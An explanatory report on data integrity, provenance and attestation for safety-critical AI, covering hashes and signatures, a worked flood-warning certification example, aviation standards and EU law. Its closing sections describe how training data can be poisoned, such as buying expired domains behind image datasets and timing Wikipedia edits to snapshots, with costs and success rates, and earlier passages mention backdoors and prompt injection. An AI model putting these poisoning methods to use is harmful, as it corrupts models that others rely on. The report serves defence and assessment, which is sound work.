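# Data Integrity and Provenance Attestation in Safety-Critical AI Systems

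## What integrity means for the data behind AI systems

Data integrity, in its simplest sense, means that nobody has altered the data without authority. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to it since. An attestation is a signed statement about data or a computation that others can verify. These ideas are older than AI, but they have become pressing for it because present systems learn their behaviour from data and then act on more data, so whoever can change the data can change what the system does. In a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such a change can be lethal. Somebody therefore has to certify that the data behind a flight controller or a diagnostic tool is what it should be, or judge a certificate from another party.

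Information security has three aims, known as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means keeping data from people who have no right to it, integrity means keeping it authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means keeping systems working when people need them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden manipulation of AI models, gives an AI example of each failure. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, breaches confidentiality. An attacker who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, breaches integrity. An attacker who floods an AI data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Operators notice the flooded data centre within minutes, but they may never notice the backdoor because the model keeps working.

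### Narrow and broad integrity

"Integrity" has two senses, and much confusion about certificates comes from mixing them up. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *The Age of Integrity* (2025), illustrates the narrow sense with an intruder who changes bank balances, deletes entries from criminal records, or murders a patient by removing the note of an allergy. The entry for *data integrity* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, likewise covers unauthorised alteration in storage, during processing and in transit. Some of the definitions NIST collects also include accidental change, such as damage from a failing disk.

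*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses "data integrity" to mean the constancy of data values. It has separate terms for whether the values are correct ("correctness integrity") and whether their source is trustworthy ("source integrity"). The industrial control-system standard ANSI/ISA-99 includes a nearly identical note, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces for the drilling industry in its entry *Data Integrity*.

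In the broad sense, data has integrity if it is correct and accurate from collection to deletion, including through every use and transformation. Schneier counts a system's failure to guarantee accuracy as an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated anything. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, add that data must be complete, with nothing important missing. Sandhu and Jajodia (1990) already cited a definition from the database literature in which "integrity" means accuracy or validity, and protection against unauthorised alteration belongs to "security".

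The definition that AI developers are now most likely to find in official guidance falls between these two. It appears in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued in May with other American agencies and with Australian, New Zealand and British ones. The guidance takes its wording from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), published by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. In the lexicon, integrity means how far people can rely on data, given its origin and history and whether it follows the rules about how it relates to other data. For data in movement, integrity is the degree to which it can be verified that no person or program has changed the data unexpectedly. ODNI treats integrity as one of nine dimensions of data quality and defines accuracy and completeness separately, so "integrity" in the joint guidance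 does not by itself mean that the data is true.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most technical protection of narrow integrity uses two tools. One is the hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. Since there are 2^256 possible hashes (about 10^77), an altered file will not match the old hash by chance, and nobody knows a practical way to construct one that does. A parity bit is a weaker check. It records only whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even, so it misses any change to an even number of bits, as Shirey points out.

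If a dataset and its hash are stored on the same server, an intruder who replaces the dataset can also replace the hash with a newly computed one, so a matching hash does not prove that the dataset is unchanged. The verifier needs either a signed hash or one obtained by a route the intruder does not control.

Signing uses a pair of keys, which are mathematically related values. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. To sign a dataset, the signer's computer hashes it and transforms the hash with the private key to produce the digital signature. A recipient hashes the data again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. The test fails if anyone has changed the data since it was signed or if someone made the signature without the private key. A signature therefore gives evidence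 of where the data came from, which a hash alone does not, as well as evidence that the data has not changed.

The recipient still has to know that the public key belongs to the supposed signer. The usual remedy is a certificate authority, an organisation that signs statements linking keys to names, and NSA encourages its use for datasets. Anyone who steals a private key can make signatures that pass verification. Neither tool stops an attacker from changing the data. Shirey says that integrity services in general detect and report changes, and that only a perfect system with no malicious users could prevent them. This weaker property, detection without prevention, is called tamper evidence.

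### A correctly signed record of a wrong measurement

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Ottenheimer and Schneier, 2025) lists the 2018 Boeing 737 MAX crash as an integrity failure. Faulty sensor data led an automated flight-control system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. If the sensor had signed each reading with a private key and the flight computer had checked each signature, every check would have passed, because the readings came from that sensor and arrived unaltered. The aircraft would still have crashed, because the readings were already wrong when the sensor signed them.

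In this example, narrow integrity holds throughout, but broad integrity fails during measurement, before there is any data for cryptography to protect. Ottenheimer and Schneier recommend signing sensor data and using diverse input channels that can check one another, but only the second measure helps against a faulty sensor.

Correct numbers can also be misread without anyone altering them. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, another case on the same list, because one program produced thruster data in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. A hash of the transmitted file would have matched at both ends, although the receiving program misread each value by a factor of about 4.4. Conversely, a nurse who corrects a mistaken dose in a record she has no permission to edit breaches narrow integrity but makes the record more accurate.

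### Why altered data becomes altered logic

Bad data produced bad results and databases needed protection long before machine learning, but machine learning has changed the role of data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule. For example, a braking controller may contain a line that applies the brakes when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. To change this behaviour, an attacker must change that line or feed it false input, and a reviewer can spot a changed line by comparing the program with the approved version.

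In machine learning, the programmer writes a training procedure rather than the rules themselves. The procedure repeatedly runs through examples, compares the model's output for each with the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the finished system, the rule for when to brake is spread across weights whose values come from training on those examples, not written in any line of code. This is why, according to the NSA, "an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic".

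Banerjee and Aarne explain why data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples to change the resulting model, is hard to detect. Tampering with finished weights tends to leave traces. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's measured error jump above the values that developers logged during training. Poisoned examples leave neither trace, because the normal training procedure produces the altered weights. Hashing the finished model does not reveal the poisoning either. A hash can expose a later swap of one model for another, which is the use Banerjee and Aarne recommend, but if a developer trains a model on manipulated data and then signs it, the signature is still valid.

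The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, because malicious code can also go unnoticed. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers slipped their code into a software company's packaging process, and Ottenheimer and Schneier report that it reached 18,000 customers and stayed undetected for 14 months. Models can also be partly inspected, since evaluators can probe their behaviour and researchers can analyse their weights. Banerjee and Aarne claim only that attacks on AI integrity are "potentially more difficult" to address. But once someone finds malicious code, a reviewer can point to the offending line. A tester who never happens on a backdoored model's trigger sees normal behaviour, and has no approved text of the rule to compare it with.

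The damage can also pass from one developer to another. NSA warns that inaccurate or malicious training material compromises the models trained on it and any further models that developers build on those. A hospital that adapts a general model for its own use therefore depends on the integrity of training data it has never seen.

### Training data and operational data

Attackers can reach an AI system through its training data or its operational data. Training data is the data from which a training procedure derives a model's weights. It includes the smaller sets that developers use for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and the judgements of people who rate the model's answers. Operational data is whatever a deployed system receives while it runs, such as sensor readings, retrieved documents and users' messages. Poisoning targets training data. Schneier's examples of attacks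 on operational data are small stickers on road signs that fool a driving system and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model is supposed to process but not obey. In both examples, the model cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious input.

A verifier has far more time to check training data than live inputs. A developer can freeze a dataset, hash it, review it for weeks and refuse to proceed, and the NSA advises aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check. A vehicle interpreting a camera image has a fraction of a second. A manipulated training set can affect every copy of the model until someone retrains or withdraws it, whereas a manipulated reading affects the decisions that depend on it. Manipulated inputs can still do lasting harm. Schneier notes, in the entries he tags "integrity", that a compromise can persist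 in an AI agent's conversation history and stored responses, and spread from there to later interactions and other agents.

User feedback, such as a rating of an answer, arrives as operational data and becomes training data once the developer uses it to update the model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could exploit this without breaking into any system. They could coax undesirable answers out of a model and rate them highly, so that the developer's own updates reinforce those answers. NSA therefore wants feedback handled to the same security standard as training data. A document can also be both training data and operational data. An encyclopedia article may be in the snapshot that trained a model and also reach the model later through a search, perhaps in a different version. A certificate for the snapshot covers only the copy used in training.

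### Whether integrity should come first

Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that integrity should now come first among the three aims. They say the early web put availability first because organisations were rushing to get information online, and that confidentiality became the priority when social media and electronic commerce filled the web with personal data. They expect the next web to be a decentralised one of AI agents and connected machines, in which integrity is "paramount". Schneier repeated the argument at the RSA security conference in March 2026. According to SC World's *RSAC 2026* (2026), he said of machines that act in the physical world, "Without integrity, you get the wrong braking distance, the wrong grid response."

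The story of successive webs is a loose sketch whose last stage is a prediction, but the case for data integrity in AI does not depend on it. Integrity matters more when software acts on data instead of only displaying it, because there may be no person to notice an absurd value before the software uses it.

Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar recommendation by arguing that integrity is neglected. Companies lose revenue and customers as soon as a service goes down, so markets already reward availability. Confidentiality has at least a starting point in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND that supplies a threat model and a defensive framework, though companies have not fully implemented it. They find no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. The joint guidance of May 2025 fills some of this gap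 for data by listing practices, but does not grade them into levels. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that an integrity failure would hurt a company's reputation much as other failures do. Their argument is a good reason to direct additional effort to integrity, but it does not show that designers should always favour integrity when it conflicts with another aim.

Engineers who run industrial plants have long faced that trade-off, and traditionally they put availability first. A ventilator can kill a patient by stopping or by delivering the wrong pressure. Shirey's glossary calls a resource "critical" if its loss would keep users from a primary function or have other serious consequences, such as injury or death.

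Many stoppages begin with bad data or bad code. Ottenheimer and Schneier cite the corrupted database file that made the US Federal Aviation Administration halt all departing flights in 2023, and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, grounding flights and shutting down hospitals. At the RSA conference, Schneier called the CrowdStrike case an integrity failure with no malicious actor. But it was an integrity failure only in the broad sense that includes correctness. The update came from the vendor, so it would have passed a signature check, but the vendor had not fully tested it. The case supports checking for correctness, but it doesn't show that stricter checks on origin keep systems running.

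Integrity checks can slow a system or even stop it. Ottenheimer and Schneier acknowledge that integrity controls take computing resources and can slow real-time applications. A controller that rejects every reading whose certificate has expired may also be left with no readings at all. How much this matters depends on whether the system can stop safely. Abandoning a training run wastes money and time but hurts nobody, so the case for putting integrity first is strong for training data. A train can usually brake. An aircraft in flight cannot pause while someone investigates a signature, so its designers have to decide beforehand what happens when a check fails, for instance whether the controller switches to another sensor or hands over to the crew. No fixed order of the three aims therefore works for all operational data.

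The other objection is that the broad sense of integrity, which includes accuracy, completeness and everything else that makes data good, may be too vague for engineers to implement or certifiers to check. Schneier's own examples range from the undo button to restarting a computer, and he lists how to test and measure integrity among the questions that still need research.

*On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* (Sandhu, 1993) orders competing definitions from widest to narrowest. The widest, by Courtney and Ware, defines integrity as meeting a prior expectation of quality. They drafted it for a NIST workshop in January 1989 that was meant to agree on a definition but did not. Sandhu objected that it does not specify what "quality" means. The table applies the five definitions to an invented set of labelled photographs for training a system that recognises road signs.

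| Definition, widest first | What breaches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data meets the quality its users expect (Courtney and Ware) | Any shortfall, including neglect | Nobody adds photographs of a newly introduced sign |
| No improper modification (Sandhu and Jajodia) | A harmful change by anyone | An authorised annotator mislabels a batch by mistake |
| No unauthorised modification | A change by someone without permission | An intruder relabels stop signs |
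| No flow from low-integrity to high-integrity data (Biba) | Mixing less trusted data into more trusted data | An engineer merges unvetted web photographs into the vetted set |
| No modification, or none that escapes detection | An undetected change of any kind | A server recompresses the images on the way |

Narrow definitions of integrity also have drawbacks. Sandhu thought the popular definition, which covers only "unauthorised modification", was too narrow because most integrity problems came from well-meaning people doing their authorised jobs. A harmful change also counts as authorised if the list of permissions allows it by mistake. Only the widest definition covers data that has become wrong because nobody updated it. For example, the signature on a two-year-old road map still verifies after the road has moved. Biba's rule poses a different problem for AI because, taken literally,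 it would forbid anyone to train a trusted model on open web text.

Sandhu made the wide sense usable by comparing it to a thermostat. Data in any large system always deviates somewhat from a perfect state, and it has integrity as long as the deviation stays within a tolerance that its users fixed in advance. An engineer can measure this if somebody names the quality and sets its limit, such as a maximum number of wrong labels per thousand or a maximum age for readings in milliseconds. "The data has integrity" is too broad a claim to certify, but a certifier can work with separate claims, each with its own evidence: that the data is unchanged since a stated time, came from a stated source, underwent the stated processing, is what the system actually used, and is accurate to a stated tolerance.

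## Deciding what must be certified and how strictly

An invented example illustrates the five claims. A developer trains a flood-warning model on 20 years of public river-level readings from 400 gauges owned by a national river agency. Each gauge reports every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, which gives 280,320,000 readings in all, leaving out leap days. In service, the model uses live readings from the same gauges to forecast levels six hours ahead. When a forecast passes a town's danger mark, the emergency service tells residents to leave. People may drown if the model misses a flood, so an assessor has to certify beforehand that nobody has manipulated its data.

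No single piece of evidence can support the statement about the training data. The engineer who runs the developer's storage can vouch for the file since last March but knows nothing about a gauge in 2009. The table splits the statement into claims that somebody can check.

| Claim | Wording for the flood model | Evidence that could support it | Whom the assessor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nobody has changed the training file since noon UTC on 2 March 2026 | A hash that an outside party recorded at that time | The outside party |
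| Source | Every reading came from one of the 400 listed gauges | The agency's digital signature on each month's readings | The agency, to guard its private key and sign only what the gauges sent |
| Processing | The developer converted all levels to metres, filled gaps of up to an hour by interpolation and changed nothing else | The raw readings, the program and a signed log of each step | Whoever signed the log, or whoever repeats the work from the raw readings |
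| Use | The training run that produced the deployed weights read this file and no other data | A signed record from the training machine | The developer's staff and the maker of the machine's security hardware |
| Accuracy | At least 999 in 1,000 readings lie within 2 cm of the true level | Inspection records, check measurements, comparison with neighbouring gauges | The inspectors, and whoever chose which readings to check |

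Accuracy is the hardest of these to support, because nobody can now measure a river as it was in 2009. The assessor has to rely on old records and physical plausibility, for example whether high water at one gauge reached the next one downstream some hours later. It also matters how often the same name appears in the last column, because if the developer keeps the only copy of the hash, signs the processing log and runs the training machine, one dishonest employee could falsify three claims at once.

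Live readings need their own version of each claim. A reading must arrive unaltered, come from the gauge it names, go through the same conversion as the training data, and be the one the forecast used. It must also be accurate to 2 cm and no more than, say, 20 minutes old. Age hardly matters for archived readings, but a live forecast needs a limit because yesterday's reading, even if accurate, is useless for predicting a flood this afternoon.

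### Why each claim needs its own evidence

A matching hash does not prove that the readings in the training file came from the gauges, because a forger could have invented them before the file was hashed. The agency's signatures can prove where the readings came from, but not what the developer did with them next. For example, a cleaning program that discards the highest 0.1 per cent of levels as sensor faults would remove about 280,000 readings, many of them from floods. An outsider can rule this out by repeating the processing and getting the same file. Even then, the training server may have read last year's copy, or an extra file as well. If it read exactly the right file, the data could still be wrong because a gauge clogged with silt read 30 cm low for three years.

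SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, describes a Qantas Boeing 737 that felt nose-heavy during take-off from Perth for Canberra on 9 May 2014. The pilots had to pull back hard to lift off, and the aircraft exceeded its calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. The rest of the flight passed without incident. Investigators found that the main cause of the problem was incorrect passenger data. A valid signature would not have exposed the error, as with the 737 MAX readings.

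*Aeronautical Information Services* (2018) also defines these properties separately. It is Annex 15 to the Chicago Convention and sets out the international rules for aeronautical data from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. It defines integrity as a degree of assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origination or authorised amendment. Accuracy is agreement with the true value. Traceability is a record of changes that lets an auditor follow the data from the end user back to the originator.

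Sometimes a supplier cannot keep data both unchanged and accurate. If it finds a wrong coordinate in official data, it must either correct the error or pass it on. RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation, has produced a document on handling inaccurate incoming data. In the flood example, a developer who corrects the silted gauge's readings should publish the corrected archive as a new version, with a new hash and a record of the change, and keep the old version.

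### Strictness according to consequence

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends on the harm it could do if false, so safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the data. ICAO assigns each kind of aeronautical data to one of three classes, based on how likely its corruption is to severely endanger an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing. Each class also used to have a numerical error rate. The last column of the table shows those old rates applied to the flood archive, with each rate treated as the chance that any one item is corrupt.

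| Class | Probability of severe risk if data is corrupt | Old rate | What ICAO requires now | Corrupt readings the old rate would allow in the flood archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | Avoid corruption during processing | 280,320 |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | Ensure that no corruption occurs at any stage, with extra measures as needed | 2,803 |
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | Ensure the same, with additional integrity assurance processes | 3 |

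ICAO's *Proposals for amendments to Annex 15* (2012) explains that the rates were removed because organisations had found it hard to prove that they complied. ANAC, the Brazilian aviation authority, quotes the 2013 edition, in which procedures have replaced the rates. The corresponding clause of the current edition, which includes amendments up to November 2025, also has no rates.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a process corrupts no more than one item in N, a tester needs about 3N independent items with no errors. For routine data that is 3,000 items, which a computer can check in an afternoon if a trustworthy reference exists. For critical data it is 300 million. Even if an inspector could compare all 280,320,000 flood readings with the true levels and found no error, the sample would be slightly too small. Instead of such testing, ICAO's 2012 proposal suggested measures an auditor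 can see, such as test flights, comparison and redundancy checks, and the qualification of staff and tools.

RTCA's standard DO-200B, *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data*, sets the amount of work required for each class. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how to apply it in an advisory circular, *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016). A safety assessment of the aircraft system that will use the data determines a "data process assurance level", which sets how much checking the supplier must do. Level 1 is the strictest. Data at level 3, whose failure has no safety effect, needs no FAA acceptance.

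The FAA accepts a navigation data supplier's processes instead of verifying each database, because there is too much data and it changes too often. It examines the supplier's quality requirements and procedures and issues a letter of acceptance, after which updates can reach aircraft without separate approval. The letter has limits that matter to an assessor of AI data. DO-200B does not cover the quality of data that governments originate, so a supplier could process the data correctly and still pass on a government's error. The FAA also leaves ultimate responsibility with the end user, normally the aircraft operator, and buying from an accredited supplier meets only part of that responsibility.

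DO-200B is no longer the latest edition. RTCA's *Q2 Digest* (2024) lists DO-200C among its newly approved publications. The committee's terms of reference, RTCA's *SC 217 TOR Rev 12* (2023), had called for work on the granularity of the assurance levels, data alteration and the numbering of requirements. The FAA's website lists its 2016 circular, which is based on DO-200B, as active, but according to RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2024), the agency planned to issue a successor by the end of 2025. A certificate that cites only "DO-200" therefore does not show which edition's requirements the supplier met.

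The assessor can use the same method to classify live flood readings, and it works well for them. A gauge just above a town needs the strictest treatment, while one on an empty moor may need less. If a simple alarm that does not depend on the model also sounds at a fixed water level, a corrupt reading has less serious consequences, and a lower class may be defensible.

Training data is harder to classify. Each reading looks routine on its own because altering one among 280 million will rarely matter, but altering a few thousand together might teach the model to ignore a certain kind of flood. The FAA recommends that a supplier who mixes data of different levels either treat the whole set at the higher level or keep the parts separate and protected from one another. Separation is difficult in training because every example can influence the same weights. It is therefore safer to classify the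 whole training set by the worst failure that any part of it could cause.

### Error rates and attackers

The old rates describe accidental errors. Those caused by failing disks and typing mistakes are not concentrated at flood peaks, so at the essential rate they would scatter 2,803 wrong readings across 20 years and 400 gauges, and the model would probably learn much the same rule. An attacker would choose which readings to change. A flood that keeps one gauge above the danger mark for six hours leaves 24 readings, so 2,803 changes are enough to hide 116 such floods. A random check of 3,000 readings, enough to support the routine rate, has only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of the altered values.

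The checksum that ICAO required at the time has the same weakness. The 2012 text kept a rule that electronic data sets of every class must carry a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a short value calculated from the data. Random damage leaves this value unchanged in about one in 4.3 billion cases, which is rare enough even for critical data. But that figure applies only to accidental damage, because an intruder can replace the checksum along with the file, just as with an unsigned hash.

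Assessors cannot estimate the missing probability from past errors, however long the record, because attackers change their methods and may wait until an attack is worth the trouble. They can instead state what an attacker would have to control. For the flood archive, they might state that someone who can write to the developer's storage, but has neither the agency's private key nor access to the outside record of the hash, cannot alter a reading without detection. An engineer can test that statement, and a reader who thinks the key is easy to steal can see which assumption to dispute.

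The FAA deals with attackers separately. Its circular requires suppliers to document how they ensure that data comes from known sources, prevent unauthorised access to data and tools, and guard against intentional corruption. These controls must become more rigorous as the assurance level rises. The ranking by consequence therefore applies to attacks as well as accidents, although the error rates apply only to accidents.

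### What other safety guidance asks of training data

Aeronautical databases mostly hold facts that a navigation computer looks up, whereas guidance for machine learning must cover data that a model learns from. That guidance has focused more on missing examples than on intruders.

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. Engineers who follow it treat a dataset much like a safety-related component. They write requirements for it, analyse how its faults or gaps could lead to dangerous behaviour, and then design, verify, validate and maintain it. A set of street photographs with no wheelchair users would fail such an analysis even if nobody had tampered with it. Vehicle cybersecurity has a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer needs both standards to cover deliberate changes to the photographs.

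The concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European aviation regulator EASA, comes closer to the five claims. EASA asks applicants to set "data quality requirements", a term DO-200B also uses. Applicants should be able to determine where data came from and trace it through the whole pipeline. They should also have mechanisms to protect it against corruption in storage, processing and transmission, and specify how accurate, complete and representative it must be.

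In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators issued joint principles on *Good Machine Learning Practice* for medical devices. The regulators ask for data that represents the intended patients, test data independent of the training data, and practices that ensure data authenticity and integrity. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider.

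All three fields also require that the data suit the task, which the five claims don't cover. A flood archive from twenty unusually dry years could be unchanged, authentic, correctly processed, actually used in training and accurate, yet contain hardly any floods. None of these documents requires a developer to give outsiders cryptographic proof of which data a training run used, so an assessor who wants evidence for that claim has to ask for it separately.

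### What the law requires

In aviation, the legal force of such texts varies widely. States must conform to the standards in Annex 15 or notify ICAO that they differ, while the annex's recommended practices describe what is desirable. The FAA's circular describes one acceptable but optional way to comply with the law, and a company that chooses it must follow it in all important respects. The European Union regulates the suppliers directly. The version of Regulation 2017/373 on EUR-Lex (2026) defines service providers to include organisations that process aeronautical data for use on aircraft.

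The most detailed binding duties for AI in general are in the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, and apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for managing their data, including its origin, its collection and operations such as labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The article therefore covers source, processing and accuracy at least in outline, but it does not prescribe hashes or signatures.

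Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Such logs could help an investigator identify which gauge readings preceded a missed warning. But the article does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, and an operator who can edit them could remove embarrassing entries.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. What is appropriate will depend largely on technical standards and regulators' judgement. A provider that fails to meet its duties for high-risk systems faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

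None of these duties applies yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars and aircraft are largely outside the scheme because legislators left them to the laws of their own sectors. It is uncertain whether the flood model would be high-risk. Annex III mentions systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services but does not mention flood forecasting, so the model's status may depend largely on whether it only predicts the water level or also decides where rescue crews go first.

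### What authorities advise

The joint guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 creates no duties of its own. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* that federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to apply it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) says its primary audience is organisations that use AI in their operations, which would include the flood-warning service as well as the developer.

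The guidance has ten general practices:

1. Source reliable data and track its provenance.
2. Verify integrity during storage and transport.
3. Use digital signatures to authenticate revisions.
4. Use trusted computing infrastructure.
5. Classify data and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store it securely.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Keep assessing the risks.

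Several of these practices bear directly on the five claims. Hashes support the claim that data is unchanged. NSA wants the original data to be signed and each person who revises it to sign the revision, which gives evidence of source and processing. It also recommends secure enclaves, isolated areas where a computer can process data without outside interference, which can contribute to evidence of use. Encryption, privacy techniques and deletion mostly serve confidentiality. The ten practices offer little on accuracy beyond advice to choose authoritative sources, although the guidance discusses quality checks elsewhere.

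NSA also advises organisations that take data or models from others to "strongly consider" requiring the provider to certify formally that its systems are free from "known compromised data". Because this covers only known compromises, a provider can sign truthfully while its dataset contains poisoned examples that nobody has found, and a provider that never looks for them can sign most easily. Undiscovered poisoning is a realistic prospect because, by NSA's figures, an attacker can effectively poison some web datasets for as little as $60.

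NSA asks more of curators, the people who assemble datasets. They should certify that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published, but only "to the best of their ability". That qualification reflects the state of the art. NSA calls filtering training data a "best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods.

A buyer can still ask for more than a bare declaration. NSA says that, ideally, curators and model providers would attest to their filtering methods and supply test results. For the flood archive, a developer might report that it compared every gauge with its neighbours on 2 March 2026, and that in a trial the same program found 95 of 100 false readings planted by a colleague. The report would not prove the archive clean, since an attacker's false readings may be harder to detect than the colleague's. But the assessor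 would at least learn how hard the developer had looked, and another team could repeat the trial.

NIST's texts are voluntary too, unless a contract makes them binding. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training. It also recommends that they track provenance where they know it and document which data has no known provenance, so that an assessor can see the gaps. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines common terms for attacks and defences and discusses the limits of the defences.

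In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Its mandatory provisions bind only those who claim to follow the standard, or whose customers or regulators insist on it. Developers who follow it must publish hashes of the model components they release so that recipients can check the components. For public training data, ETSI assumes that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They must therefore document how they obtained the data and where it came from, and should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If the river agency announces next year that someone falsified its readings on a particular weekend, a developer with such records can find out whether its model was trained on them.

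## How public training data can be manipulated

Developers train large language and image models on billions of web pages and pictures by strangers, far more than anyone could check by hand. The web has no single owner, unlike the flood archive, where one agency owns every gauge and an assessor knows whose signature to ask for. The table shows the steps from a page's publication to its use in training.

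| Step | What happens | Who can change the data |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Someone puts text or an image on a website | The site's owner, anyone who later buys its expired address, and anyone who can edit or comment |
| Crawling | A program visits the page and saves a copy | The crawl's operator, and the site, which can send the program a different page from the one readers see |
| Extraction | Software strips out menus and code and keeps the text | The software's maintainers |
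| Filtering | The developer discards duplicates, unwanted languages and poor text, and sometimes has a model rewrite the rest | The developer and the makers of the filters |
| Storage | A curator publishes the data, or only a list of web addresses | The curator's staff, intruders and, for a list, the owner of each address |
| Training | The developer downloads the data and runs the training program | The developer's staff and the maintainers of the download tool |

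Website owners, wiki editors and commenters can alter public training data without access to the developer's systems, so researchers have measured how much of a training set they could change.

### Images replaced after a dataset listed them

The large public image datasets of the early 2020s were lists of web addresses where the images could be found. LAION-5B, for example, had five billion addresses, each with a caption. Its images would have filled several hundred terabytes, and privacy and copyright concerns also discouraged curators from republishing them. Developers had to download each image from its original site, sometimes years after the curator had seen it.

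*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit that delay. A website's domain name is leased, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can take it over and serve different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address.

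Researchers looked for expired domains in ten datasets. In LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, 0.29 per cent of the images were on expired domains, compared with 6.48 per cent in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. The curators of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day they released it, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000.

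At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. The researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists. They logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

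The researchers also tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged because an attacker cannot edit the dataset's list of captions. An image-recognition model trained on the altered data gave the chosen picture the attacker's label for 60 per cent of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter flagged 90 per cent of the chosen harmless pictures as indecent.

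The NSA's figure of $60 for effective poisoning conflates two findings. That sum would have bought control of an arbitrary 0.01 per cent of the images, but the attack that Carlini and colleagues tested needed images with suitable captions, and they allowed a budget of $1,000 for it. A serious attacker could easily afford either sum.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, although 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M changed measurably between its release in November 2021 and August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found none that looked malicious. Some sites had only re-encoded their pictures. A changed image is therefore very weak evidence of an attack.

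Publishers have only partly addressed the problem. By the time the paper appeared at a 2024 security conference, six of the ten datasets came with image hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, could check them. Both the hashes and the check were optional, because strict checking also discards images that were altered for innocent reasons. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes at all. An assessor should ask whether a dataset has image hashes and whether the developer checked them when downloading.

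### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia for developers, who are not allowed to crawl its live pages. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies a page while it contains a false statement, the statement stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the live page a minute later.

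The program copies articles on a published schedule and in a predictable order, so an attacker could make an edit just before an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They made no edits, for ethical reasons. From 18 months of public edit records, they estimated that an attacker could usually get within an hour of the right moment. About 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour. Using the distributions of timing errors and reversion times, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles in a snapshot.

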